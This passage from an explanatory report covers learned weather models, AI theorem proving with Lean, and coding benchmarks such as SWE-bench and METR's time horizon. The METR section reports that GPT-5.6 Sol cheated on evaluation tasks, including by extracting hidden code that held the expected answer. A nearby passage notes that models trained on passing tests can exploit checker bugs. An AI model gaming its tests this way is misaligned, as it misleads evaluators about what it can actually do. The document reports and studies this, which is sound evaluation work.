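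GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES over the whole year at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES beat all three learned models at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days. The learned models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and they predicted too few records. Their errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were capped near the old extremes. HRES also underestimated record heat and wind, but by much less. The researchers found the same pattern in 2018. *Turning Up the Heat* (2025) had already found a milder version in the United States, where GraphCast's forecasts were slightly too cool before and during heatwaves.

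A yearly average doesn't show this weakness, because heat records made up fewer than one in 1,000 of the temperatures in the 2020 test. Suppose a learned model is wrong by 1° on ordinary days and 5° on record days, while a physical model is wrong by 1.2° and 2°. Over 999 ordinary days and one record day, the learned model's average error is 1.004° and the physical model's is about 1.2°. The learned model has the lower average error even though it is less accurate on the record day, when people most need a warning.

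### Hedging, or a failure to extrapolate?

The learned models in Zhang and colleagues' test each gave a single forecast, close to the average of the possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that this made the comparison with HRES unfair. If the record is 38°C and tomorrow has an equal chance of reaching 30°C or 40°C, a model that forecasts the average, 35°C, will not predict a record even if its probabilities are exactly right. Selecting extreme events after they happen can also favour a model that predicts extremes too often, so Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast and HRES on cases where both had forecast a record as well. HRES still did better.

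Hedging is a better explanation for the learned models predicting too few records than for their larger errors on those records. If the temperature reaches 40°C, the forecast of 35°C has a squared error of 25, while a model that picked 30°C or 40°C at random would average 50 on such days. HRES had smaller errors on records, so it probably had some advantage besides not hedging. The learned models may have failed to extrapolate, or HRES may have gained from being scored against an analysis made with the same physical model.

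Biegert and colleagues tested how much information the hedged forecasts contain about extremes. Their method converts each single forecast into probabilities using the weather that followed similar forecasts. If half of the days with a forecast of 35°C reached 40°C, that forecast becomes a 50 per cent chance of reaching 40°C. After this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi usually gave more information about extremes than HRES, including at record-breaking levels. However, the researchers fitted the conversion to the same 2020 weather they used for the test. The result therefore shows how informative the forecasts could have been after an ideal correction, which nobody could have made at the time.

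Newer learned models avoid the problem of a single hedged value by producing ensembles. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against the IFS ensemble on forecasts of 2022 land temperatures up to five days ahead. They also included the IFS ensemble with a standard statistical correction, because weather services usually correct a physical model's output before publishing it.

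They scored the predicted chance of a record with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 otherwise). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if a record is set and 0.49 if it isn't.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the uncorrected IFS, heat records three days ahead | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
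|---|---|---|
| IFS, uncorrected | – | 39–45% |
| IFS, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

Both learned ensembles did clearly better than the uncorrected IFS. The statistical correction removed most of the IFS's complete misses, but the corrected version predicted records too often, and its Brier score was still worse than those of the learned models.

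These results depend on what counts as the true weather. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth for their main results. It contained 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the learned models lost most of their advantage, and the IFS was better at predicting records three days ahead. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models were better again. Their Brier scores for records were 7 to 10 per cent better than the IFS's at three days and 16 to 19 per cent better at three and a half days. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in a learned ensemble, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the IFS.

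The newer models' results therefore weaken the case that learned systems forecast record heat badly. But the test covered only one year and didn't include cold or wind, where Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness as for heat. ECMWF has also improved its physical ensemble since the test. Wessel and colleagues accept that learned models may still have trouble beyond their training data.

### Records in one place and records anywhere

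A local record may still resemble weather from elsewhere in the model's training data. The temperature that broke London's record in July 2022 would not be unusual in Seville. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines one example, the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In ERA5, an average of 60 mm of rain fell around the city in 12 hours, almost twice the 33 mm maximum in the training data for that area.

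GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm of rain five days ahead. FuXi got the timing and place right but forecast less than the old maximum. The physical model also forecast the storm well, according to ECMWF. Sun and colleagues found that the training data contained many storms of the same kind elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, with as much rain or more. They concluded that GraphCast and AIFS had probably learned from those storms, and they found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker rain around Dubai.

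Their earlier experiment with FourCastNet, another learned model, tested the difference more directly. When they removed all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from the training data, the model could not forecast category 5 cyclones, the strongest kind. When they removed those cyclones from only the Atlantic or only the Pacific, the model could still forecast category 5 cyclones there, because it had learned from strong ones in the other ocean. A learned ensemble could therefore do well on most local heat records and still fail on a storm or heatwave stronger than any in its training data.

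Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS tends to make tropical cyclones too weak in daily use as well, so its errors in intensity are generally larger than those of the IFS, though it predicts the cyclones' positions much more accurately. A forecaster with access to both systems might reasonably use AIFS for a cyclone's path and the IFS for its strength.

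## Mathematics: from the Logic Theorist to language models

Mathematicians can check a proof as soon as someone writes it down, and if every step follows from earlier ones, the theorem is proved for good. Programs have searched for proofs since 1956. In 2026 language models began solving research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and much of the evidence that they succeeded comes from hand-designed programs that check proofs.

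### Working backwards from a theorem

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist in 1956 and described it in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957). It is often called the first AI program. Its task was to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.

One of these theorems is "p or not p", where p can be any statement, such as "it is raining". The Logic Theorist started from the theorem and looked for something that would imply it, instead of deriving everything that follows from the axioms until the theorem turned up. One axiom is "(A or B) implies (B or A)". With "not p" in place of A and "p" in place of B, it becomes "(not p or p) implies (p or not p)". The second half is the theorem, so it is enough to prove the first half, "not p or p". If that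 is already on the list of known theorems, the proof is complete. If not, it becomes the new goal, and the search continues from there. MYCIN later worked backwards from its goals in much the same way.

Most of these steps don't lead to a proof, and the number of candidates multiplies with each step. If ten known theorems could apply at every step, there are 100 candidates after two steps and 10^8, or 100 million, after eight. A quick test that rejects half of the candidates at each step would leave 5^8, or 390,625, after eight, which is 256 times fewer. The Logic Theorist used tests of this kind, such as checking whether two expressions had a similar structure. Newell, Shaw and Simon called such rules of thumb heuristics. They save a lot of work but can reject a step that the proof needs.

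The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than theirs. These theorems were fairly easy, though. Theorem 2.85 involves three statements, each either true or false, so anyone can confirm it by checking eight cases. That check isn't a proof from the axioms, which the Logic Theorist was designed to find, but it shows how simple this part of mathematics is. The program's language had no numbers or shapes, so it couldn't express most mathematical problems.

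### Two ways to solve a geometry problem

Geometry allows a closer comparison, because researchers have tested old and new methods on the same 30 problems. The problems come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Solving one often depends on adding a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. For example, suppose two sides of a triangle, AB and AC, are equal, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. A line from A to D, the midpoint of BC, splits the triangle into two smaller ones, ABD and ACD. These have three matching pairs of sides, so the angles at B and C are equal.

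AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, is a hybrid system for such problems. Its hand-designed engine applies fixed rules to derive everything it can from the given facts. If the engine doesn't reach the conclusion, a language model proposes a construction, such as the point D, and the engine tries again. One could add infinitely many points, so the model has to guess which are worth trying. It learned from problems and proofs that its makers' own software had generated, without human examples. A bad guess wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because the engine still has to derive the conclusion.

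Wu's method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wenjun designed in the 1970s, turns the problem into algebra. Take the theorem that a triangle inside a circle has a right angle if one of its sides is a diameter. Put the ends of the diameter at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the third corner at (x, y). That corner lies on the circle, so:

x² + y² − 1 = 0

The two sides that meet there form a right angle if:

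(x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0

Multiplying out the second equation gives the first, so the theorem is true. A harder problem produces many equations. Wu's method arranges them so that each brings in one new unknown, then divides the conclusion by each in turn, using a version of long division. If the remainder is 0, the theorem holds, except perhaps in special cases such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line. No step requires a guess, but the expressions can become enormous, and readers can rarely see from the calculation why the theorem is true.

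DeepMind reported that AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 problems, while Wu's method solved only 10. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) describes a second attempt using that method, alone and combined with others.

| Method | Learned part | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, as first reported | None | 10 |
| Wu's method, run again | None | 15 |
| Wu's method plus older deduction methods | None | 21 |
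| AlphaGeometry | Language model that proposes constructions | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry plus Wu's method | Language model that proposes constructions | 27 |

Rerunning Wu's method cut AlphaGeometry's lead over the hand-designed methods from 15 problems to ten, and adding the older deduction methods cut it to four. This hand-designed combination solved 21 problems on a laptop, with a limit of five minutes per problem.

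Even the remaining lead is uncertain. Wu's method solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry missed. The other deduction methods are essentially AlphaGeometry's own engine, so the hand-designed combination must have solved only those two of the five, while AlphaGeometry solved six that the combination missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3 times in 10. The combined score of 27 is more informative because it shows that the two approaches fail on different problems, as DXplain and the language models did in diagnosis.

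DeepMind then improved its system. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the second version solved 84 per cent of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54 per cent for the first. (The first version scored higher on the earlier test, 25 out of 30, because that test left out some of these problems.) Researchers have also continued to work on hand-designed rules. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) claims gold-medal performance for a method that uses heuristics to choose its extra points.

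Outside geometry, language models improved quickly. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaGeometry 2 and another DeepMind system, AlphaProof, together scored one point below the gold-medal mark. Both relied on formal languages that a computer could check. A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold level by writing proofs in ordinary language, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). Each got full marks on five of the six problems.

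### Known answers and open problems

Like school contest problems, the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, are hard but have answers that somebody already knows. Tier 4, its hardest part, contains research-level problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent.

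The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems after the first score, and the corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. Even if the same share of the original Tier 4 had been faulty, and the best model of 2025 had unfairly lost the marks for every faulty problem, its true score would still have been under 50 per cent, so most of the gain must be real.

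Astra did far worse on problems that nobody had solved. Epoch gave it 68 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, with a fixed budget for each, and it solved two, which would still have been remarkable a year earlier. A benchmark's author has to know the answers, so its problems can be solved with existing methods, while an open problem may need a method that doesn't exist yet.

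In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The model had found existing papers that he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. This was useful, but only as a literature search. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a much stronger result on another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this result the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

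### What Lean can check

An ordinary proof leaves out steps that an expert reader can fill in, and mistakes can go unnoticed in these gaps. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is a programming language in which people or models can write a mathematical statement and its proof with no gaps. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step against fixed logical rules. For example, the kernel accepts B if a proof has established A and "A implies B", but it rejects A if the proof has established only B and "A implies B". The Logic Theorist also used the rule that allows the first of these steps, but in reverse, to search for a proof.

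The kernel is a hand-designed program that checks a proof the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it. A language model can produce a convincing paragraph with a false step in it, but a working kernel would reject that step. Developers also use kernels in training, because a program that reliably tells valid proofs from invalid ones can mark millions of attempts without a human grader.

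Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the problem people had in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone forgets the word "positive" when entering this into Lean, the statement becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and a model could "disprove" the theorem in one line. Lean would correctly accept the disproof, but the result would be worthless. Someone has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it depends on, with the original problem.

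A valid proof of the right statement may also be of little interest. Anthropic used dozens of Claude agents, copies of its model that work together, to write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines of code. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a human effort to do the same since 2024, compiled the code. But he thought people learned nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians have accepted a proof of the theorem since the 1990s.

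The kernel can have bugs, and AI agents have become good at finding them. Lean's developers published reports on such bugs twice in August 2026. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a formal proof that con-leche can't accept a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, and people wrote other checkers separately, in other programming languages, so Claude's proofs don't have to be checked only by a program Claude wrote. A false theorem would have to exploit a flaw in every checker to pass them all. Breitner, who supervised the work, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to.

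### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as air and water, and physical weather models rely on versions of them. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds that grow without limit. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

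On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had proved that such a flow can break down. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, and another model spent 17 hours turning the result into Lean code.

A month later a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code and the written paper do not contain the same proof. Hansen thinks the code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). So the central claim probably still holds, but Lean did not check the argument in the paper.

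How much the system found on its own is also disputed. Two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had been working on related problems and alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. In November the two mathematicians announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of problems. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to the study of which problems computers can solve approximately, and a claimed solution to a problem about "free group factors" that dates from the 1940s.

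*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. It had given the model about 4,000 problems in all, so by OpenAI's count the model fully solved about 234 of them, or 6 per cent. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, far less than the Navier–Stokes proof took.

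Leech and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reported that people had still not checked this systematically. The other manuscripts have weaker support. OpenAI withdrew three, none of which had a Lean proof, within a day because of a sign error. It revised another 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification.

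Experts disagree, partly because they are judging different things. One manuscript claims to prove a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, was judging the result's importance when he wrote that a person who had done this would win "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). Other mathematicians have complained about the writing. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reported that some researchers found explanations that made no sense and results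 that other people had already published.

The number theorist Dongryul Kim has mixed feelings about a manuscript on a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem. The result removes some technical difficulties from his own work, but in late November nobody had verified the proof, and Kim doubted that anyone understood it (72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article). To use the result, he would have to rely on a proof that may be wrong.

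OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It claimed to have proved the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to point in every direction, for any number of dimensions. It also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast certain problems can be solved. It released the model's output on both, but specialists had only begun to study it. The third announced result was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Proving this is half of a Millennium Prize Problem.

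OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof of the third result secret and asked five outside physicists to assess it. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, stated the right problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* also quotes the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem. He called the proof a very important milestone and noted that it built on work by Tadeusz Balaban from the 1980s. Witten knows of no comparable earlier work on the other half of the problem, the "mass gap", and guesses that a solution is far off.

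### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to the hypothesis, all of them except some well-understood ones have a coordinate, called the real part, equal to 1/2. OpenAI's October manuscript claimed only that none of the points has a real part above 7/8.

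On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no conventional paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared "full confidence" in the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

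Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own tests and reports, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that all 175,187 files passed and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for most of OpenAI's October results, because outsiders have checked both the steps and the statement. It also means that the October claim about 7/8 is true, whether or not the manuscript's own proof is right.

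Explaining the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version still rests on 13 numbered assumptions that the guide doesn't prove. The Clay Institute's rules require a published solution, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years before it will consider awarding the prize.

The proof also depended on human work. Alpöge steered the research towards a promising approach, though he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people had built. Mathematicians are also reading a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI. They have to check it by hand because he hasn't released a Lean version that a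 computer could check.

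## Writing software: successive language models compared

Lean can check a proof because someone has written down exactly what the proof must establish. Hand-designed programs that write other programs (program synthesis) need an equally exact specification. For a sorting program, a person has to state that the output must be in order and must contain the same items as the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification. *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger, 1980) turned the specification into a theorem, that a suitable output exists for every input, and extracted the program from its proof. Other systems search through possible programs. They need a small programming language because the number of candidates multiplies with length, as it did for the Logic Theorist. Flash Fill, which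 Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, works from a few examples instead of a specification, but it only rearranges text, such as turning "Ada Lovelace" into "Lovelace, A."

None of these systems could act on a complaint that the export button crashes when a file name is long, so comparing them with language models on everyday programming would make little sense. The useful comparison is between earlier and later language models.

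### How a coding agent works

In a coding agent, a language model writes commands and the scaffolding, the software around it, carries them out.

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program rejects 29 February 2028. The scaffolding gives the model this report and a list of the commands it can use. The model writes a command to search the files for "February". The scaffolding runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model uses this longer text to write its next command, which opens one of the files. A line in that file sets the length of February to 28 days in every year. The model writes a replacement that adds a day every fourth year, then a command to run the project's tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the expected answers. One test fails because 1900 was not a leap year. The scaffolding adds the error message to the text, and the model tries again.

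The tests check the agent's code roughly as Lean's kernel checks a model's proofs, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought of. If no test had covered 1900, the agent would have stopped with a wrong calendar. Developers also train models by rewarding attempts that pass tests, so models get a lot of practice at passing tests in particular.

### SWE-bench, from 2 per cent to 81

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known test of this kind of work, contains 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, the model gets a bug report or request and the project's code as it was before a person fixed the problem. The scoring program then runs tests that failed before the person's fix and passed after it, along with older tests that should still pass. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 45 of the problems (1.96 per cent).

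Some of the problems were unfair, for instance because the report was too vague. In 2024 OpenAI had programmers review a large sample and, with the benchmark's makers, published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that had passed the review. OpenAI reported that the same model, GPT-4o, scored 33 per cent on this set and 16 per cent on the original.

By early 2026 the best models solved about 81 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. The rise from 2 per cent in 2023 somewhat exaggerates the progress, because the later models were tested on fairer problems and had better scaffolding. The 2023 models had to write the whole change without running any code. But scores on the same 500 problems rose from 33 to 81 per cent in less than two years.

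In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said that it no longer measured coding ability well. Its reviewers examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 per cent of the set. At least 82 of these (59.4 per cent) had tests that reject correct solutions. For example, a test might call a new function by a name that isn't in the bug report, so correct code that uses any other name fails. OpenAI also found signs of contamination, meaning that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. For example, models could reproduce the human-written fix. Contamination is hard to avoid because the projects' bug reports and fixes are public.

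Tests that reject correct code lower the score. A model that wrote perfect code for all 500 problems but failed the 82 with faulty tests would score about 84 per cent, and the best models of early 2026 were already near that limit. Contamination raises the score, especially on the faulty problems, because a model that has memorised the original fix can reproduce the name that the test requires.

Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 problems. Faulty tests reject ten of its correct solutions, which leaves 70, but it has memorised the fixes to six problems it could not otherwise have solved, so it scores 76. Working back to 80 requires knowing the size of both errors. Faulty tests lower the scores of old and new models alike and hide differences between the best ones, but contamination can favour newer models, because their training text is more likely to include the problems.

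Lenient tests also raise scores. Tests check what code does but not whether anyone would want to maintain it. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of some of the projects to review changes by AI agents that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after the researchers adjusted for inconsistency in such decisions. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

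### The time horizon

Models keep reaching the top score on benchmarks like this one, so METR measures progress on a scale without a fixed maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half of the time. A task's length is the time skilled people take to complete it, regardless of how long the model takes.

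METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. One task, which Understanding AI describes, is to speed up a financial program by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip without changing what it does. People need about eight hours for it. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

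chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^β)

This is the same curve as the spam filter's, with β × log(horizon / task length) as the total. The procedure chooses the horizon and β that best fit a model's successes and failures. If the horizon is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success on a one-hour task, 80 per cent on a 15-minute task and 20 per cent on a four-hour task. A larger β makes the curve fall more steeply.

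| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first five figures come from a table that METR (2026) published in January, based on 228 tasks, up from 170. The margins of error are wide. For GPT-5 the 95 per cent range runs from about two to eight hours, and for Claude Opus 4.5 from just under three to about twelve.

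The measured improvement also depends on the choice of tasks. Epoch AI calculated from METR's first set of tasks that GPT-5's horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. With the larger set it is 61 times as long, because the estimate for GPT-4 fell and the one for GPT-5 rose. Both figures show an enormous improvement in under two and a half years, but they differ too much for either to be treated as precise.

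The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's January table, the doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors wrote that he considers the long-run rate the study's most important result and the figure for any single model much less reliable. He had no idea, for example, whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half.

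### A correction, and the 80 per cent horizon

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which had included a penalty for steep curves. The penalty flattened every curve slightly, which exaggerated the horizons of the strongest models. Suppose a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on one-hour tasks. Its 50 per cent horizon is four hours if β is 1, but 16 hours if β is 0.5, because the curve is flatter. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on earlier ones. The table gives the corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

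The curve's shape also means that doing better on easy tasks can lower a model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. When METR recalculated the model's 50 per cent horizon as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better record on easy tasks made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

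People who want to hand over work usually need a model to succeed more than half the time. A model's 80 per cent horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, is much shorter than its 50 per cent horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's first estimates for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours at 50 per cent but only a little over an hour at 80 per cent. Some work needs a success rate of 98 per cent or more, and METR has too few tasks to estimate a horizon for that.

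The 50 per cent figure is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also varies with the kind of work. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter.

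### Why METR distrusts its latest readings

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half of the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, but the newest models could do almost all of the tasks it had. Its tasks included 31 with an estimated length of eight hours or more, and none over 30 hours. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR relied on estimates for the rest.

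*How to game the METR plot* had already criticized the original set for containing just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the best models' horizons lay for much of 2025. A few tasks can change the result a lot. Without the tasks that METR had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thought the high scores were probably legitimate.

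In June a different problem came up with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the model's apparent successes were cheating. On one task, for instance, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding, and the result depends almost entirely on how one counts it:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
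|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The lowest is below the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, but this does not show that the newer model was worse, because under the usual rule a model gets no credit for a task it cheated on, even if it might have been able to do the task honestly.

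By September METR was testing new models differently. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 only five tasks, chosen for their relevance to AI research (METR, 2026). One was a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on a limited budget. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next attempt to extend the scale, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

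### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Epoch AI, the organisation behind FrontierMath, avoids the ceiling in another way. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of benchmarks, including tests of programming, mathematics, science and general knowledge. Most models have been tested on only some of these benchmarks, so a plain average would be misleading, because a model tested only on easy ones would score too high.

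Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. They assume that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (ability − difficulty)))

where α determines how quickly scores on a benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and an α of 2, GPT-5 would score 50 per cent and GPT-4 about 11.

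The method can compare two models that have never taken the same test. If an old model and a middling one have both taken an easy test, and the middling one and a new one have both taken a hard test, the middling model links the other two. The researchers fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula doesn't use the models' dates, yet the ability of the best models rose steadily over time.

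Epoch's published index uses the same method with larger numbers. Across its editions, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The best score rose about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and nearly 16 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi's *AI #195* puts it level with Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on the index.

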